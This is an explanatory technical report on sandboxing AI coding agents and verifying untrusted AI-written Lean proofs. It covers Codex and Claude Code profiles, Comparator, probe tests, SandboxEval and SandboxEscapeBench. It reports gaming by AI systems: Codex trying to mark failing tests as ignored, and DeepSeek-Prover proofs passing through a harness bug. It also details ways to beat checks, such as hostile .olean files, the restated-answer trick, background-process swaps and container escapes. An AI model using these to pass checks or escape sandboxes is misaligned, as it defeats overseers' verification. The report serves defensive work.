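":tmpdir" = "write"

[permissions.build-and-test.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
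"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
"tests" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.build-and-test.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.build-and-test.network.domains]
"packages.example.com" = "allow"
```

The first line selects the profile. The other rules work like this:

- `":minimal" = "read"` lets commands read the system files that common tools need. No other rule grants reading outside the project and the temporary folder, so generated code can't read the developer's SSH keys or other projects.
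- `":tmpdir" = "write"` and `"." = "write"` let the build write to a temporary folder and the project. They are the only rules that grant writing, so code can't change shell startup files or installed programs elsewhere.
- `".git" = "read"` and `".codex" = "read"` stop code from planting a hook or changing the agent's settings.
- `"tests" = "read"` stops code from rewriting its tests. It can still read them and copy the expected answers. Changing `read` to `deny` would prevent that, but a test runner in the same sandbox couldn't read the tests either.
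- `"**/*.env" = "deny"` hides files that often hold passwords. On Linux, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, so the rule can miss one that another program creates while the command is running.
- `"packages.example.com" = "allow"` lets the build download packages from one server and stops it from contacting any other.

A rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path, so `tests` can be read-only inside a writable project. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile rather than starting from scratch, because the new profile then keeps the built-in protections. This profile doesn't extend one, so it has to include its own protection for `.codex`.

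The setting `enabled = true` turns on network access but doesn't start the proxy by itself, and under Codex's older settings, a command with network access and no proxy can connect anywhere. Before anyone relies on the network rule, the job's owner should run a command that tries to reach an unlisted server and make sure the connection fails.

### The strictest case

A function that only adds up a list of numbers can have a far stricter profile. In their ACM Queue column *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh build a "filter sandbox" for code that only turns input into output.

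A trusted parent program creates two pipes and starts a child process with no environment variables and three open channels, for input, output and error messages. The child then switches on seccomp in its simplest mode, which limits the child to the system calls to read, write and exit. If the child tries to open a file, the kernel kills it, so seccomp's inability to read file names no longer matters. The child reads the numbers from one pipe, calls the untrusted function and writes the sum to the other pipe.

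The parent process also checks how the child ended, using only the part of the exit status that the kernel sets, because the child could have chosen the rest.

This arrangement could protect a test's verdict as well as the machine. If the tests stay in the parent, the generated function can't alter them. The always-equal object that passes the HumanEval harness's checks wouldn't work either, since only bytes cross the pipe and the parent would turn them into an ordinary number before comparing it. The parent must read those bytes carefully, because the child might send data designed to exploit it.

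But ordinary programs make many other system calls before they do anything useful, for example to load shared libraries and allocate memory. Kelly and Fuh got zlib, a widely used compression library, to run by linking everything into a single file and writing a small replacement for the memory allocator. Python would be awkward because the interpreter normally opens files whenever a program imports a module.

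A more serious problem for generated code is that a malicious library can include a constructor, a function that runs before the main program, and use it to open a file before the sandbox exists. Kelly and Fuh demonstrate this attack, then limit their claims to benign libraries that malicious input might hijack. A pipeline that treats its generator as untrusted can't assume the generated code is benign, so it would also need an outer sandbox, such as bubblewrap, that takes effect before the untrusted program starts.

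Even after the switch, the child can loop forever or return false answers. It can often read the clock without a system call, and it can get random numbers directly from the processor, so a program could pass its tests and later behave differently. If the child crashes, Linux may also send a copy of its memory to another program. Kelly and Fuh think their sandbox is probably better at hindering vandalism than at stopping every leak.

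### How the developers test the profiles

The Codex repository contains tests that run commands inside the sandbox to attempt actions the profile forbids. OpenAI (2025) added one in August that makes a project writable on macOS and checks that `.git` stays read-only. The fix for the missing `.codex` folder came with a test named `sandbox_blocks_first_time_dot_codex_creation`. In April 2026, OpenAI added tests that try to read denied files through both tools that Codex uses to run commands.

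Tests of permitted actions matter too, since a sandbox that refused everything would pass all the tests above. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a test to check that a writable folder stays writable when it is inside a denied folder within a writable project. OpenAI also checks that Python's locks for coordinating processes still work.

One of the February tests searches a system file from inside the sandbox to confirm that the no-new-privileges flag is set. The test sometimes failed because the search took slightly too long, so the developers gave it more time. According to the same note, the suite runs no tests on systems other than Linux. A developer who runs it on a Mac could therefore see no failures without having tested the Linux sandbox.

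Users can run their own probes. `codex sandbox linux`, followed by a command, runs that command in Codex's sandbox, and the macOS version can log what the sandbox refused. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home directory. The attempt should normally fail, provided the user declines any offer to retry outside the sandbox. The user has to ask Claude to create the file because a command that the user types directly usually runs unsandboxed.

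### When the sandbox can't start

If a program required for sandboxing is missing or the platform has no supported sandbox, as on native Windows, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit instead.

Even when the sandbox is working, Claude may request to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code normally requires the user's approval first, but not in the mode that bypasses permissions. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables these retries.

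Codex has become stricter when namespaces are unavailable. OpenAI explains that an earlier Linux version used only Landlock if the system denied it the namespaces it needed, which left `.git` without its read-only mount. By April 2026, Codex warned users at startup if bubblewrap couldn't create a namespace, and it rejected sandboxed commands on the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, where bubblewrap can't create namespaces. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex falls back to a bundled copy.

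Ubuntu restricts which programs can create these namespaces, but it allows the system's copy of bubblewrap to do so. When Codex switched to a bundled copy in version 0.115.0, it began to fail on Ubuntu machines where the system's copy worked. OpenAI fixed this by making Codex use the system's copy when one is installed.

Containers often block bubblewrap as well. OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox inside it. A malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories. Claude Code has a sandbox mode for containers that Anthropic says "considerably weakens security".

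### How strong each boundary is

These protections can be ranked by what code has to do to get past them.

| Protection | Where it acts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only gate, or a rule about command text | Before the code runs | A construct or spelling that the list lacks |
| Guard in the same process | In memory that the code can change | Another route to the hidden function |
| Operating-system profile | In the host's operating-system kernel | A bug in that kernel or the sandbox, or anything the profile allows |
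| Substitute kernel, such as gVisor | Between the code and the host's kernel | Bugs in both kernels |
| Virtual machine | Around a separate operating system | A bug in the software that runs the virtual machine |

The order matches Anthropic's comparison of ways to isolate Claude Code, in which a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation. For a code generator, the largest gap is between the second and third rows, because breaking a correct operating-system profile requires exploiting a flaw in software that many people examine.

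The ranking does not account for what the owner puts inside the sandbox. A Seatbelt profile that makes the tests read-only protects the verdict better than a virtual machine that leaves them writable.

### Profiles that break builds

Strict profiles can stop legitimate work. The developer of Strument, another coding tool, writes that a profile that breaks the project's tests at the start is "a sandbox that gets switched off within the hour". According to Claude Code's documentation, `docker` doesn't work in its sandbox, the JavaScript test runner Jest can hang, and Git can't connect over SSH on macOS. An earlier version of Codex wouldn't start its sandbox if a folder on the writable list didn't exist, a check that OpenAI later judged too strict.

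A broken build can also lead the agent to damage the tests. An OpenAI developer using Codex to work on Codex itself noticed that it sometimes tried to mark two tests as ignored. Both needed a network connection, which Seatbelt correctly blocked. The developer worried that such a change could get into the code unnoticed and disable a test for everyone, and added a variable that indicates when the sandbox has turned the network off. In a pipeline with no human reviewer, making the tests read-only would be safer.

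However, a sandbox also removes many interruptions. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. TrueFoundry, which sells related services, repeats this figure, but it comes from the developer and doesn't measure how many builds failed or how many users turned the sandbox off.

Strument lets sandboxed code write to the caches where compilers store earlier results. Its developer argues that a model that corrupted them could sabotage only its own work. That is too optimistic for a verification pipeline, where a later, trusted build might reuse a file that generated code planted in the cache. A separate cache for each run avoids this but slows builds.

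When a tool needs access to another folder or server, adding that access to the profile is much safer than exempting the tool. An exempt tool runs with the user's full access, so if it executes a script in the project, the agent can rewrite that script first to run its own code outside the sandbox. For unattended runs, Anthropic considers sandboxing shell commands insufficient on its own and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

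## Comparator: judging untrusted Lean proofs inside a Linux sandbox

A program that judges Lean proofs runs the same few commands every time, so its sandbox can permit much less than a coding tool's, which has to permit whatever a developer's project needs. But the program also has to protect the verdict, which requires checks that no operating-system profile can supply.

Comparator combines such checks with a sandbox. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built it with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems on Kaggle (Reservoir, *Comparator*). In *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) asked its developer, Henrik Böving, how Comparator would work, and Böving's answers explain why it has so many steps.

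### Two files and their settings

The person who sets a problem writes `Challenge.lean`, which states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The solver supplies `Solution.lean`, which repeats the statement and proves it. A very easy challenge might be:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := sorry
```

The matching solution would be:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
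```

A settings file tells Comparator what to check:

```json
{
  "theorem_names": ["swap"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
  "enable_nanoda": true,
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution"
}
```

`theorem_names` lists the theorems the solver has to prove. `permitted_axioms` normally holds Lean's three standard axioms. The optional `enable_nanoda` setting also checks the proof with nanoda, a separate proof checker written in Rust.

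If Comparator accepts, each listed theorem in Solution has the same statement as in Challenge, uses only the permitted axioms and has passed the proof kernel. A person still has to read Challenge, but not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. Rute suggested extracting Challenge automatically from an AI system's own files. Böving thought this could easily produce the wrong statement, because Comparator is designed for a fully trusted Challenge and a Solution that may be "arbitrarily evil".

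### From build to verdict

Comparator carries out steps 1 and 2 for Challenge, repeats them for Solution, and then goes on to step 3.

1. It builds the file in a sandbox. This is the only step that runs the solver's code. The sandbox stops a metaprogram in Solution from rewriting Challenge or tampering with the rest of the machine.
2. It exports the result to text in another sandbox. The build leaves a compiled `.olean` file, and a program called lean4export prints the declarations in it. If the solver has rigged the `.olean` file, the attack reaches only the exporter, which can do little except send text to Comparator.
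3. It compares the statements. Comparator finds every declaration that the theorem's statement depends on, directly or through other declarations, and requires each one to be identical in both files. This defeats redefinition, including new notation and altered keywords, which Hatfield's list of banned words could not exclude.
4. It checks the axioms behind the proof. A proof that relies on `sorry`, on native evaluation or on an axiom of the solver's own fails here.
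5. It replays Solution in the proof kernel. This catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a check, and proofs from a build that had kernel checking switched off.

Rute knew of another trick: crashing Lean at the right moment so that it never records the theorem and a checker finds nothing wrong. Comparator rejects such a file because the theorem it was told to look for is missing.

The comparison in step 3 is syntactic, so Comparator can reject a legitimate proof when the elaborated forms of two statements differ, even if Lean's logic treats the statements as equal. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu described how his team checked results from Seed-Prover, an AI prover. They used a looser comparison that accepts statements that are equal by definition, but it still raised a few false alarms when a standard header line changed a statement slightly. Comparator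 would have rejected the same proofs.

Joseph Myers asked whether a solver could tamper with Lean's built-in definitions. Böving conceded that this was possible, though unlikely, for definitions the challenge didn't use. The current version closes most of that gap by always comparing the built-in declarations that the proof kernel treats specially.

Comparator's core logic was 176 lines of code in October 2025. Comparator spends most of its running time building and exporting. Checking a proof of one Erdős problem took 20 seconds on a single processor core, including a fresh check of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. That is fast enough for a final verdict but too slow for reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for each accepted proof and expensive processors sit idle during the check. Böving guessed that training needs an answer within about a second.

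Jannis Limperg and Rute asked for a fast mode that accepts Mathlib without checking it. Böving refused, because "it passed Comparator" would then have more than one meaning. Rute warned that without a fast and reasonably secure checker, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean.

### Why Comparator doesn't load compiled files

lean4checker's weakness with crafted `.olean` files comes from the way Lean imports them. Lean maps the file straight into its own memory and follows the pointers in it, which is fast but lets whoever made the file put arbitrary data into the memory of the program that will judge it.

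*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents a file that uses a malformed number to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the file. Comparator rejected it because the export had turned the number into ordinary digits, so the proof no longer worked.

SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours. Böving argued that the number was a distraction and that similar attacks would follow. Each expression in Lean's memory carries a hash, a short fingerprint that the kernel uses when testing whether two expressions are equal. Böving was almost willing to bet that someone could forge one. The kernel can't guard every pointer it follows. Comparator avoids the problem by reading text and building the objects itself, using only the constructors of safe Lean code.

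The replay still happens in Comparator's own process. Its developers accept this because the worst result they foresee is the kernel accepting a bad proof, which could happen just as easily in a separate process. This failure is possible, since the Lean Language Reference notes that some of the kernel bugs fixed in 2026 still apply after the export and affect Comparator unless a checker such as nanoda also runs.

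### What the sandbox permits

The sandbox comes from landrun, a small program that starts a command under Landlock rules. Comparator's documentation gives the read and write permissions. The May 2026 security notes for lean-eval, a benchmark scored by Comparator, give the execute permissions for the build. Those notes were published by leanprover, the Lean developers' GitHub account.

| Stage | Read | Write | Execute |
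|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Whole file system | The project's `.lake` folder and `/dev` | The Lean toolchain, Git and files in `.lake` |
| Export | Whole file system | `/dev` | At least the exporter |
| Comparison, axiom check and replay | No sandbox | No sandbox | No sandbox |

The build needs to write to `.lake` because Lake, Lean's build tool, puts its output there. Comparator also passes on only a few environment variables, so access keys in the parent's environment don't reach the solver's code.

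The build can still read keys stored in files, because it can read the whole disk. Böving said in January 2026 that the permissions already block network access, so the worst a hostile proof could do was probably to copy data from one place to another. If the operator later publishes the `.lake` folder, anything copied into it is published too. He called the permissions coarse and was uneasy about `/dev`, where Linux presents hardware and other devices as files.

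The execute permissions are meant to stop a metaprogram from starting a background process that outlives the build and swaps `Solution.olean` before the export. lean-eval's developers consider this attack impossible because, in their test, the sandbox refused to start a shell or any other program they tried except `lean`. That conclusion looks too strong, because `lean` can itself run programs and the rules also allow execution inside `.lake`, where the solver's code can write. A successful swap would still gain the solver little, since Comparator already treats that file as hostile.

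Reusing the folder is riskier because `.lake` can also hold the project's copy of Mathlib, and a hostile build that altered it could affect the next run. According to Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, by autumn 2026 the benchmark's main scoring setup made its shared packages read-only inside the sandbox.

lean-eval has also moved away from landrun. Its version of Lean includes Comparator as the command `lake comparator`, uses bubblewrap for the sandbox, and always requires both the Lean kernel and nanoda to accept a proof. In May the benchmark had still been running without nanoda, which its developers listed as a weakness. Shipping everything together also removes a common source of failed set-ups. Hanson had spent part of January on an "incompatible header" error and got Comparator working only by going back to an older release of Lean.

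### What the guarantee assumes

The documentation for the landrun version attaches these conditions to its guarantee:

- The user controls or trusts Challenge, everything it imports and the project's build settings.
- Nobody has already compiled Solution, or any other hostile file, in the same environment.
- landrun and lean4export are installed, landrun works correctly, and Solution doesn't exploit a bug in it.
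- Lean's proof kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, it is enough for one of the two checkers to be correct.
- The user running Comparator has no administrator rights.

Trusting landrun also means trusting the operating system and the hardware. On a Linux kernel without Landlock, landrun runs the command with no sandbox and gives no warning, so lean-eval tests that the sandbox is working before it scores a submission.

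landrun has a known weakness too. The documented command starts Comparator through `systemd-run`, a Linux tool that can launch a program with extra restrictions, and adds the setting `RestrictAddressFamilies=~AF_UNIX`, which forbids Unix sockets. Reservoir explains that this guards against a vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix. It doesn't describe the vulnerability, but the setting suggests that sandboxed code could use a Unix socket to get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Anyone who starts Comparator directly on an older system loses this protection.

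A user who doesn't want to rely on landrun can supply a `.lake` folder already built safely elsewhere, so Comparator doesn't need to build Solution.

The condition about earlier compiling put off Boris Alexeev, who works on Erdős problems with AI systems. He often spends a long time on a solution, so he has nearly always compiled it by the time it is finished. Rute answered that authors can compile as often as they like if they keep the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and run the final check on a fresh machine. He added that Comparator would still be the best checker available for someone who broke the rule, because he thought the attack the rule prevents was beyond the AI systems of the time, December 2025. It would be unwise to rely on that opinion now.

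### Answering a question by restating it

Some problems ask the solver to supply an answer as well as a proof. Comparator calls the blank for the answer a definition hole, and the problem's author lists it in a setting called `definition_names`. Suppose the question is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is true:

```lean
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem resolve : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
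```

`Prop` is Lean's type for statements, and the double arrow means "if and only if". The author wants the solver to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then prove the theorem. But a solver can write this:

```lean
def Answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem resolve : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds, and `Iff.rfl` proves that any statement is equivalent to itself. `Answer` has the right name and type, and Comparator can't require its content to match Challenge because the solver was asked to supply that content. The proof uses no forbidden axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The submission therefore passes every check without settling whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

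Comparator originally rejected all problems of this kind because the definition changes between the two files. It now accepts them, but according to Reservoir, another verifier, possibly a person, must always check the answer. For a yes-or-no question, the author can more simply write two ordinary challenges, one stating the conjecture and one stating its negation, and accept a proof of either. That doesn't help with a problem such as "find all numbers with this property", where a correct answer can take many forms, some of which only restate the question.

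### How often the statement or the harness is wrong

Even if Comparator has no holes, it can only confirm that a proof matches the statement in Challenge. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mistakes in the statements of five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their programs search for risky patterns, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor, and report a finding when they cannot automatically prove the pattern harmless. Some findings include a machine-checkable certificate that the problem is impossible to prove or trivially true.

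| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| miniF2F (seven versions) | 244 to 488 | 37 to 193 | 0 to 13 |

Across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, the programs reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them certified (399 in one sentence of the paper). These totals count a mistake once for each version that contains it, and most findings are only warnings. ProverBench stands out because its files produced 199 findings about axioms. A solver could cite those axioms without proving anything, but Comparator's axiom check would block that. The other benchmarks have fewer than three certified findings per 100 problems. The true error rate must be higher, since these programs can't check whether a statement means what its author intended.

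A certified fault can make a problem impossible to solve. One FormalMath problem defines the set of values of a² + 1 and the set of values of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and asks for a proof that the first set is a proper subset of the second. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean's natural numbers a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. As a result, b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, and the second set loses the numbers 1 and 2. The first set still contains 2, so the statement is false and Comparator would reject every honest attempt to prove it.

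The opposite fault makes a problem trivial. An early CombiBench problem concerned an infinite repeating word and assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of it. But every word has period 0, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the assumption was contradictory and anything could be proved from it. Comparator would have accepted a one-line proof that used this contradiction.

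These faults change scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 problems with certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of these problems before the corrections. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing ProofNet's overly weak statements lowered the provers' scores. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the overall effect, but they show that a proof attempt can fail because the benchmark's statement is faulty.

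AI systems can help find such mistakes, though somebody has to check their warnings. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

The harness can also be wrong. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful lemma. The tactic left a hidden `sorry` in the proof, a second error stopped Lean before it recorded the theorem, and the usual warning never appeared. A harness that looked only for error messages therefore counted the proof as a success. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, passed this way. No human attacker planned these false acceptances, whether the model learned to use the bug in training or hit it by chance.

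Ammanamanchi and colleagues appear to be mistaken in saying that Comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug. By their own account, Lean never recorded the theorem, so Comparator would have failed to find it in the export and rejected the proof.

### Who needs protection from hostile proofs

Hanson's post in January 2026 started an argument about whether this matters to ordinary Lean users. Vlad Tsyrklevich could see why AI companies would care about cheating in proofs, but asked why anyone else should. He was more worried about his own computer. To read a Lean proof properly, a user opens it in an editor, which runs the proof's code. An attacker who compromised a Mathlib code reviewer could then reach everyone who runs that reviewer's work, including users who never open a stranger's file.

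Böving replied that Comparator was meant for people who run automated competitions, including ones that pay out through a blockchain. He admitted that it was partly marketing. People post fake proofs online and claim that Lean is broken, and the developers can't answer them all. It helps to have a judge that nobody can fool without finding a real bug in the kernel. He thought Tsyrklevich's concern was fair, and pointed out that Comparator's sandbox also limits what a proof can do to the machine.

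Tsyrklevich wasn't persuaded. He doubted that blockchain competitions would succeed, and the one site mentioned, Theorem Marketplace, used play money. A sandbox that each user had to set up would also leave him at risk from anyone who hadn't done so, so he wanted one built into the editor and on by default. Böving said this might happen in the longer term, but that supporting every operating system would take far more work than confining a few commands on Linux.

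Tsyrklevich is right about the typical mathematician, and Comparator does not protect someone who opens a hostile file in an ordinary editor. For a pipeline that checks AI-written proofs, the DeepSeek case supports Böving, because it arose without a blockchain, prize or malicious author. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator only for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. That advice fits poorly with its rule that unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious. Training a model on the checker's verdict is also effectively a competition, because the model is rewarded for proofs that pass and keeps trying.

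## Tests that attempt forbidden actions

A sandbox profile can be correct even when the operating system enforces none of it. Corgea, a security vendor, lists such a fault, with a severity score of 8.8, in a Python package for running untrusted code. The package lets a user choose which folders the code may use and switch off the network. On a machine where Landlock was unavailable, it silently ran the code in an ordinary child process and kept the user's policy in memory. Inspecting that policy would have shown `network=False`, even though the code could open connections and read files outside its permitted folders.

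Reading the settings can't reveal such a fault, but a capability-escalation test, or probe, can.

### What a probe needs

Suppose a profile lets generated code write to `/work/out` and nowhere else. A short Python probe attempts one write that should fail and one that should work:

```python
def try_write(path):
    try:
        with open(path, "w") as f:
            f.write("probe")
        return "written"
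    except OSError as error:
        return error.strerror

print(try_write("/home/ana/probe.txt"))
print(try_write("/work/out/probe.txt"))
```

The pipeline starts this script exactly as it would start generated code. A trusted program outside the sandbox then checks the disk, and the test passes only if the second file exists and the first doesn't. The printed messages help with debugging but don't determine the result, because some sandboxes give a program a private, temporary copy of a folder, where a write can succeed without changing anything on the host.

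The script writes to `/work/out` to show that it ran. If Python were missing or the sandbox crashed on startup, no file would appear in the home folder, and a test that checked only that folder would pass.

| Situation | Write to the home folder | Write to `/work/out` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox works | Refused | Succeeds | Pass |
| The sandbox has failed open | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fail |
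| The script never ran | No attempt | No attempt | Fail |
| The profile is too strict | Refused | Refused | Fail |
| The folder `/home/ana` doesn't exist | Fails anyway | Succeeds | Pass, wrongly |

The tester can catch the mistake in the last row by running the script once without the sandbox, on a machine where it can do no harm. Both files should appear. If the first doesn't, something other than the sandbox is stopping the write.

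A probe should also do no damage if the sandbox fails. It can create a small file instead of deleting a large one, as an attacker would, or look for a fake password that the tester planted.

### The two probes that run before every lean-eval score

Testing the sandbox was especially important for the Lean benchmark lean-eval while it still used landrun, because landrun can fail open without warning. If that had happened, a submitted proof would still have built and received a score, so nobody would have noticed.

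leanprover's security notes of May 2026 describe four probes. The first builds a mock project whose `Submission.lean`, the file that a solver normally supplies, attempts five writes during the build:

- to the shared temporary folder `/tmp`
- to the home folder
- to a path outside the project, reached through its parent folder
- through a symbolic link in `.lake` that leads out of that folder
- to a file named `inside-ok` within `.lake`

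Only the last of the five may succeed. The least obvious is the symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path. Its path begins inside the permitted folder, so a sandbox that compared only the text of paths would allow the write. The probe fails if landrun has failed open, because the outside writes succeed, or if the build never ran, because `inside-ok` is missing.

The second probe tests which environment variables reach the submitted code. It first adds decoys to the parent process's environment, including variables named like a GitHub token, an Amazon access key and the benchmark's own private key. Another decoy is `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux setting that can make a program load a library chosen by someone else. Inside the sandbox, `PATH`, `HOME` and `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC` must be present. `LEAN_PATH` and `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, which Lake sometimes adds, are also allowed, but the test fails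 if any other variable is present.

Searching only for the decoys would have missed any kind of secret the developers hadn't thought to plant. The three required names also show that the code ran, since an empty list would otherwise look as if no secrets had been exposed.

Both probes run automatically on changes to the benchmark's code, which can stop a bad change from entering the project. They run again before each submission is scored, which can catch a change in the machine. The machine can change because the jobs use GitHub's `ubuntu-latest`, a label that GitHub moves to newer systems over time.

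The probes don't test every restriction the sandbox is meant to enforce. The write probe uses a mock project, and the developers acknowledge that it could miss a fault if Comparator's real policy came to differ from the one tested in the mock. None of the four probes attempts a network connection, although Böving's view that a hostile proof could do little more than copy data depended on the network being closed. A network probe would be easy to add, but it would need its own control, because a connection also fails when the server is down. The same server would have to answer a request from outside the sandbox at about the same time.

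### Probes that someone has to run by hand

The third probe attempts the attack in which a background process outlives the build and replaces the compiled solution before the export.

When the developers ran the attack on 4 May 2026, it stopped at the first step because the sandbox blocked every program it tried to start except `lean`. The block is useful, but it left untested whether such a process would survive the end of the build and whether it could win the race against the exporter. The developers accept this and say that if a future version permits a program such as `sh`, they will assume the attack works until they have shown otherwise.

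A stronger probe would also write a harmless program of its own to `.lake` and try to start it there.

The fourth probe tests a command that runs outside the sandbox. lean-eval starts Comparator through `lake env`, which sets environment variables and then launches another program. If `lake env` also executed submitted Lean code, that code would run on the host before any sandbox existed. The probe writes a `Submission.lean` whose commands print a marker when Lean runs them. It then uses `lake env` to start a program in that project, once directly and once through a second `lake env`, and passes if no marker appears.

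This test passes when no markers appear, but a misspelled command would also produce no markers. The natural control is to build the same file in the sandbox and require the markers to appear.

The developers rerun both probes on a Linux machine after changing the relevant versions. Their notes also describe the `lake env` probe as part of every test suite run, so it isn't clear how often that one runs.

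In April 2026, a change to the submission pipeline broke the rule that its preparation step must not build anything a submitter controls, which risked running submitted code outside the sandbox. The developers reverted the change in May. The write probe could not have caught the problem, because it tests Comparator's sandbox and the preparation happens before Comparator starts. Finding such a flaw requires a list of every step where the pipeline handles submitted files. The lean-eval notes now list 18 such steps, only one of which runs submitted Lean.

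### Why the versions are fixed

A probe's result applies only to the version of the software it ran against. In April, leanprover was still telling users to install landrun from its `main` branch, which can change at any time, because the latest numbered release lacked fixes that Comparator needed. Two people who followed that instruction a week apart could have installed different versions. According to Reservoir, landrun's version string was unreliable, so checking it wouldn't have revealed the difference.

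By 4 May the project had specified an exact commit for landrun, lean4export, Comparator and the ready-made GitHub scripts that run the jobs. A commit is a snapshot of source code whose identifier depends on its exact contents. The project had also specified exact versions of Go and Python, and an automatic check now rejects any edit that refers to a version that can later change. If the versions were not fixed, whoever controlled one of those outside projects could alter the benchmark's sandbox without approval from anyone at lean-eval.

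To update landrun, a developer changes the pinned commit everywhere it appears in the benchmark and its separate submission system. The automatic check and the first two probes must pass. The developer then runs the other two probes by hand and revises the security notes if either result has changed. Until someone does this work, the known bugs in the pinned version remain.

lean-eval has fixed the version of its newer sandbox too, at bubblewrap 0.12.0, and Reservoir describes an installer that verifies the download's checksum. The May finding that the sandbox would start only `lean` was a finding about Comparator's rules under landrun, and someone has to establish it again for bubblewrap.

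### SandboxEval: the same tests for any Linux sandbox

lean-eval's developers wrote their probes for one pipeline. SandboxEval is a general suite of 51 tests, written in Python, that a team can run in the scoring step of its own evaluation system.

| Group | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing information | 19 | Environment variables, running processes, folder contents, file owners |
| Changing the file system | 17 | Creating, overwriting or deleting files, changing permissions |
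| Communicating with the outside | 8 | Web requests, SSH, email, cloud storage |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Filling the disk, gaining administrator access, shutting down the machine |

Rabin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand after trying to generate them with three small versions of Code Llama, an older coding model. On average, only about 16% of the generated tests were valid Python, and 40% were valid after the researchers removed the explanations mixed in with the code.

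They ran the suite on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff already ran untrusted code under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with limits on resources and time, read-only copies of the data and almost all network traffic blocked.

The most useful finding was that code inside the sandbox could read several environment variables that held keys, internal addresses and hashes. This prompted the researchers to review whether the container needed those variables. The sandbox was otherwise working, so a test that only tried to break out would have missed the problem.

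On Dyff, code could write only in `/tmp` and `/proc`, the folder in which Linux presents information about processes as files. It couldn't open the administrator's home folder, and all eight attempts at outside communication failed. In a control run without a sandbox, on a researcher's laptop, the same eight attempts succeeded, as did the attempts to shut down or restart the machine. The control shows that the network tests can work, so their failure on Dyff is much stronger evidence that the sandbox blocks outside communication.

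The file tests are weaker evidence. Rabin and colleagues didn't want to damage a system that might be badly configured, so they read files and system details directly but mostly used the code's access rights to infer whether it could change or delete anything. They also tested the dangerous operations indirectly. For example, they took the ability to write random bytes to a folder as a sign that code might fill the disk.

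Access rights don't always show what a program can do in a sandbox like lean-eval's. Landlock doesn't change a file's ordinary permissions, so a permission check can show that a program may write to the file. Landlock blocks the program only when it tries to open the file for writing. SandboxEval's method of inferring danger from access rights could therefore report a danger that doesn't exist, and trying to write to a disposable file would be more reliable.

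The label "denied" is also ambiguous, because Rabin and colleagues used it both for permission errors and for tests that didn't return what they expected. They recorded information about temperature sensors as "denied" on Dyff, but a rented cloud machine may have no sensors that software can read. They also recorded the attempt to occupy resources as "denied", although users can run heavy calculations for long periods within a limit. A pipeline's owner would need to respond differently to a permission error, an empty answer and a capped calculation, so it would be better to record them separately.

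### SandboxEscapeBench: a model as the tester

A scripted test covers only the actions its author thought of. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI models a command line inside a container and asked them to find a way out. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which announced the benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, on 23 March 2026.

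Each of its 18 scenarios contains a deliberate weakness with a known solution. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, such as a container started with far too many privileges. The other six involve the host's operating-system kernel, through a bug or a setting that weakens the separation between container and host. AISI also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations.

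The container runs inside a virtual machine, and a short secret text, the flag, is stored in the virtual machine's file system. A model succeeds if it submits the exact flag, which it shouldn't be able to read without leaving the container. A model that escapes is still inside the virtual machine, separated from the computer running the experiment. The model is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not what the weakness is. It has internet access but no search tool, and nobody is watching for intruders.

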